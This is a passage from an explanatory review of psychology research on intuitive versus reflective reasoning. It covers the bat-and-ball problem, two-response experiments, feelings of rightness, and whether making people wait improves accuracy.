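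A common explanation of the mistakes is that people are "cognitive misers" who avoid the effort of checking. If so, people who get the problems right should usually take longer. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, tested this with 391 people and found only a weak correlation between response time and accuracy. On the bat-and-ball problem, 259 people gave the tempting answer and only 15 gave another wrong answer. Right answers to this problem took longer than tempting ones, as Stupple and colleagues expected from the miser explanation, but they did not find this difference on the other two problems.

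Stupple and colleagues argue that some people get the answers wrong because they lack the mathematical skill or working memory. They call people who put a lot of effort into a misguided method "cognitive wastrels". De Neys, Rossi and Houdé, whose work they summarise, suggest that people misread the bat-and-ball problem as saying that the bat costs $1, instead of $1 more than the ball. Ten cents is the right answer to that easier problem, so people who recheck the subtraction will only confirm it. They have to reread the question to find the mistake.

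Experiments by Thompson and colleagues support the view that time isn't enough. They printed the problems in a hard-to-read form, which slowed people down but did not generally improve their accuracy. In two of the experiments, accuracy improved only among people with higher scores on the SAT, another college admissions test. Stupple and colleagues note that other researchers interpret this evidence more cautiously.

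Time pressure can still make answers worse. *Does the Cognitive Reflection Test Work with Chinese College Students* (2024) describes an experiment in which it made students significantly more likely to choose the tempting wrong answer. These students were unusually good at such problems. Without strict time pressure, they got 68 per cent of bat-and-ball problems right online and 87 per cent with pen and paper. A deadline can hurt the performance of people who know how to solve a problem more than that of people who would get it wrong anyway.

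### Right from the start, or repaired by reflection?

A person who gives the right answer after 30 seconds may have thought of it immediately and spent the rest of the time checking it. Researchers separate a first idea from a later correction by asking people to answer the same problem twice.

*Adieu Bias* describes a typical procedure. People first memorise a pattern of four dots in a three-by-three grid. They then have to answer a problem before a deadline, here 3 seconds, which is about as long as people in earlier tests needed to read the text and click an option. Next they pick out the dot pattern from four choices, then see the problem again and give a final answer with no time limit. The deadline and the memory task are meant to leave little capacity for careful thought the first time.

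In *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) used this method in seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem. Many people who ended with the right answer had already given it under pressure, and in experiments of this kind that was more common than correcting a wrong first answer on reflection. Bago and De Neys conclude that people who solve the problem often use the extra time to verify a correct intuition. In earlier experiments, reported in *Fast logic* (2017), they also found that correct first answers came quickly and with high confidence, even when a tempting wrong answer was available.

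It doesn't follow that most first answers are right, or that reflection is useless. The table illustrates the general pattern with invented results for 100 people.

| | Right after reflection | Wrong after reflection |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 14 | 1 |
| Wrong at first | 8 | 77 |

Of the 22 people who end up right, 14 (64 per cent) were right at first. Reflection still raises the number of right answers from 15 to 22, but it corrects only 8 of the 85 wrong first answers (about 9 per cent). A researcher who looks only at the people who succeed will therefore see mostly good intuitions and miss that most people start with a wrong answer and never correct it.

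People often keep wrong answers after thinking longer. Raoelison and De Neys (2019) gave people 50 standard and control versions of the bat-and-ball problem. On the standard problems, both first answers and answers after reflection were mostly wrong throughout the experiment. *Metareasoning* (2025), a review of research on how people monitor their own reasoning, describes similar results from a study in which people thought aloud. Most people who answered correctly gave the right answer from the outset, and many who gave a tempting wrong answer kept it after thinking further.

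The two-answer method has some weaknesses. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition on complex reasoning tasks* (2025) acknowledges that no one has established how short a deadline or how hard a memory task must be to prevent deliberation, so some people may do some quick algebra before their first answer. Isler and Yilmaz (2022), in *How to activate intuitive and reflective thinking in behavior research*, add that a difference between the two answers could come from the pressure on the first, the extra thought before the second, or both. People may also stick to their first answer because they have committed to it, which would make the method underestimate how much reflection can help.

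Researchers also disagree about why fast answers to reasoning problems are right. Bago and De Neys think that people can have logical intuitions, perhaps because they have practised the relevant principles until they no longer need to work through them. *Logical intuitions or matching heuristics* (2025) discusses the rival explanation that people respond to a surface feature that happens to go with the right answer. Both explanations predict fast, correct answers, but someone who relies on a surface feature would go wrong when it pointed to a wrong answer, so their success would be closer to luck. New problems in which the logic and the surface feature point to different answers would be a better test than a shorter deadline.

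### The feeling of being right

People decide whether to keep thinking partly by how right their first answer feels. Researchers study this feeling by asking people to rate it after their first answer, then measuring how long they rethink and whether they change their minds. *Response generation, not response execution, influences feelings of rightness in reasoning* reports two experiments in which answers that came sooner felt more right. When an answer felt less right, people spent longer rethinking it and were more likely to change it.

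The experiments also varied how long it took people to enter an answer, and this had no effect on the feeling. People seem to rely on how quickly the answer comes to mind. The link between the feeling and rethinking is still a correlation, so the difficulty of the problem could contribute to both.

Speed is often a reasonable guide to accuracy, because quick answers to easy problems are usually right. On Gonthier's matrix test, students' confidence was also fairly informative. The correlation between a student's confidence in each answer and whether it was right averaged 0.47 with no time limit and 0.43 with a 10-minute limit, which was not a reliable difference. The students with the time limit seemed to know that they were doing worse.

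The feeling misleads people when a wrong answer comes to mind as easily as a right one would. "Ten cents" comes to mind almost at once and uses the numbers in the question, so people have little reason to doubt it. Someone who has solved a hard matrix item may feel less sure, because each rule took effort to find.

However, De Neys, Rossi and Houdé found that people who answered "10 cents" to the bat-and-ball problem were less confident than usual, and *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow* (2023) reports that people who give tempting wrong answers often sense that their answer conflicts with something in the problem. But they can feel this doubt without knowing what is wrong. A person who feels uneasy may check the subtraction, find that $1.10 minus $1 is 10 cents, and become more confident in the wrong answer.

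### Making people wait

If people stop too soon because an answer feels right, making them wait might help. *Pause before action* (Shirasuna, Kagawa and Honda, 2025) tested this with a simple visual task in which 123 Japanese adults judged whether a grid was more than half black. The answer options appeared immediately for one group, after 1 second for another and after 2.5 seconds for a third. Waiting 1 second improved accuracy, but waiting 2.5 seconds brought no significant further gain and irritated people more.

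Shirasuna and colleagues also simulated people who adjusted an estimate step by step, with a small penalty for each step. On average, it was best to stop after about 23 steps for a hard grid and 28 for an easy one, out of a possible 150. Without the penalty, it was best to stop after 95 to 100 steps. They had assumed that the penalty grows steadily while the improvement in accuracy levels off, which made it almost inevitable that stopping early would be best. The experiment is better evidence than the simulation that a short pause can be enough, but only for a task in which people simply have to look longer. People may need minutes to find a hidden rule, or may never find it.

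A short required delay may barely change how long people think about reasoning problems. Isler and Yilmaz randomly assigned 3,667 British adults to 18 conditions and gave them a set of problems with tempting wrong answers. The median time for the whole set was 93 seconds for people given no special instructions, 100 seconds for those told to think for at least 10 seconds about each problem, and 139 seconds for those told to think for at least 20. Most people were evidently already spending nearly 10 seconds or more on a typical problem, so a study that used only the 10-second delay would barely test the effect of extra time.

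*Intuitive and deliberate decisions can be accounted for by the same cognitive process model*, a 2026 study of judgements based on several imperfect clues, suggests why waiting may not be enough to improve an answer. In its model, people automatically look for the interpretation that best fits the clues, whether they decide quickly or slowly. When they deliberate, they also monitor the result and may change which information they use. If this model is right, someone who waits but keeps considering the same information in the same way is likely to reach the same answer. Other theories hold that people who deliberate switch to a step-by-step method, in which case telling people to deliberate could help more than having them wait idly for the same time.

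Isler and Yilmaz also describe an earlier online experiment of theirs in which asking people to justify each answer in a sentence or more significantly improved their scores on a similar test. Brief training also improved scores. People answered three questions that illustrated common errors, learned why the tempting answers were wrong and wrote down what they had learned. But explaining answers also takes time. In the 2022 experiment, people who had to do so took 389 seconds over the set, more than four times as long as those with no special instructions. To separate the benefit of explaining from the benefit of time, researchers would need to compare them with people who spent equally long on the problems without having to explain their answers.
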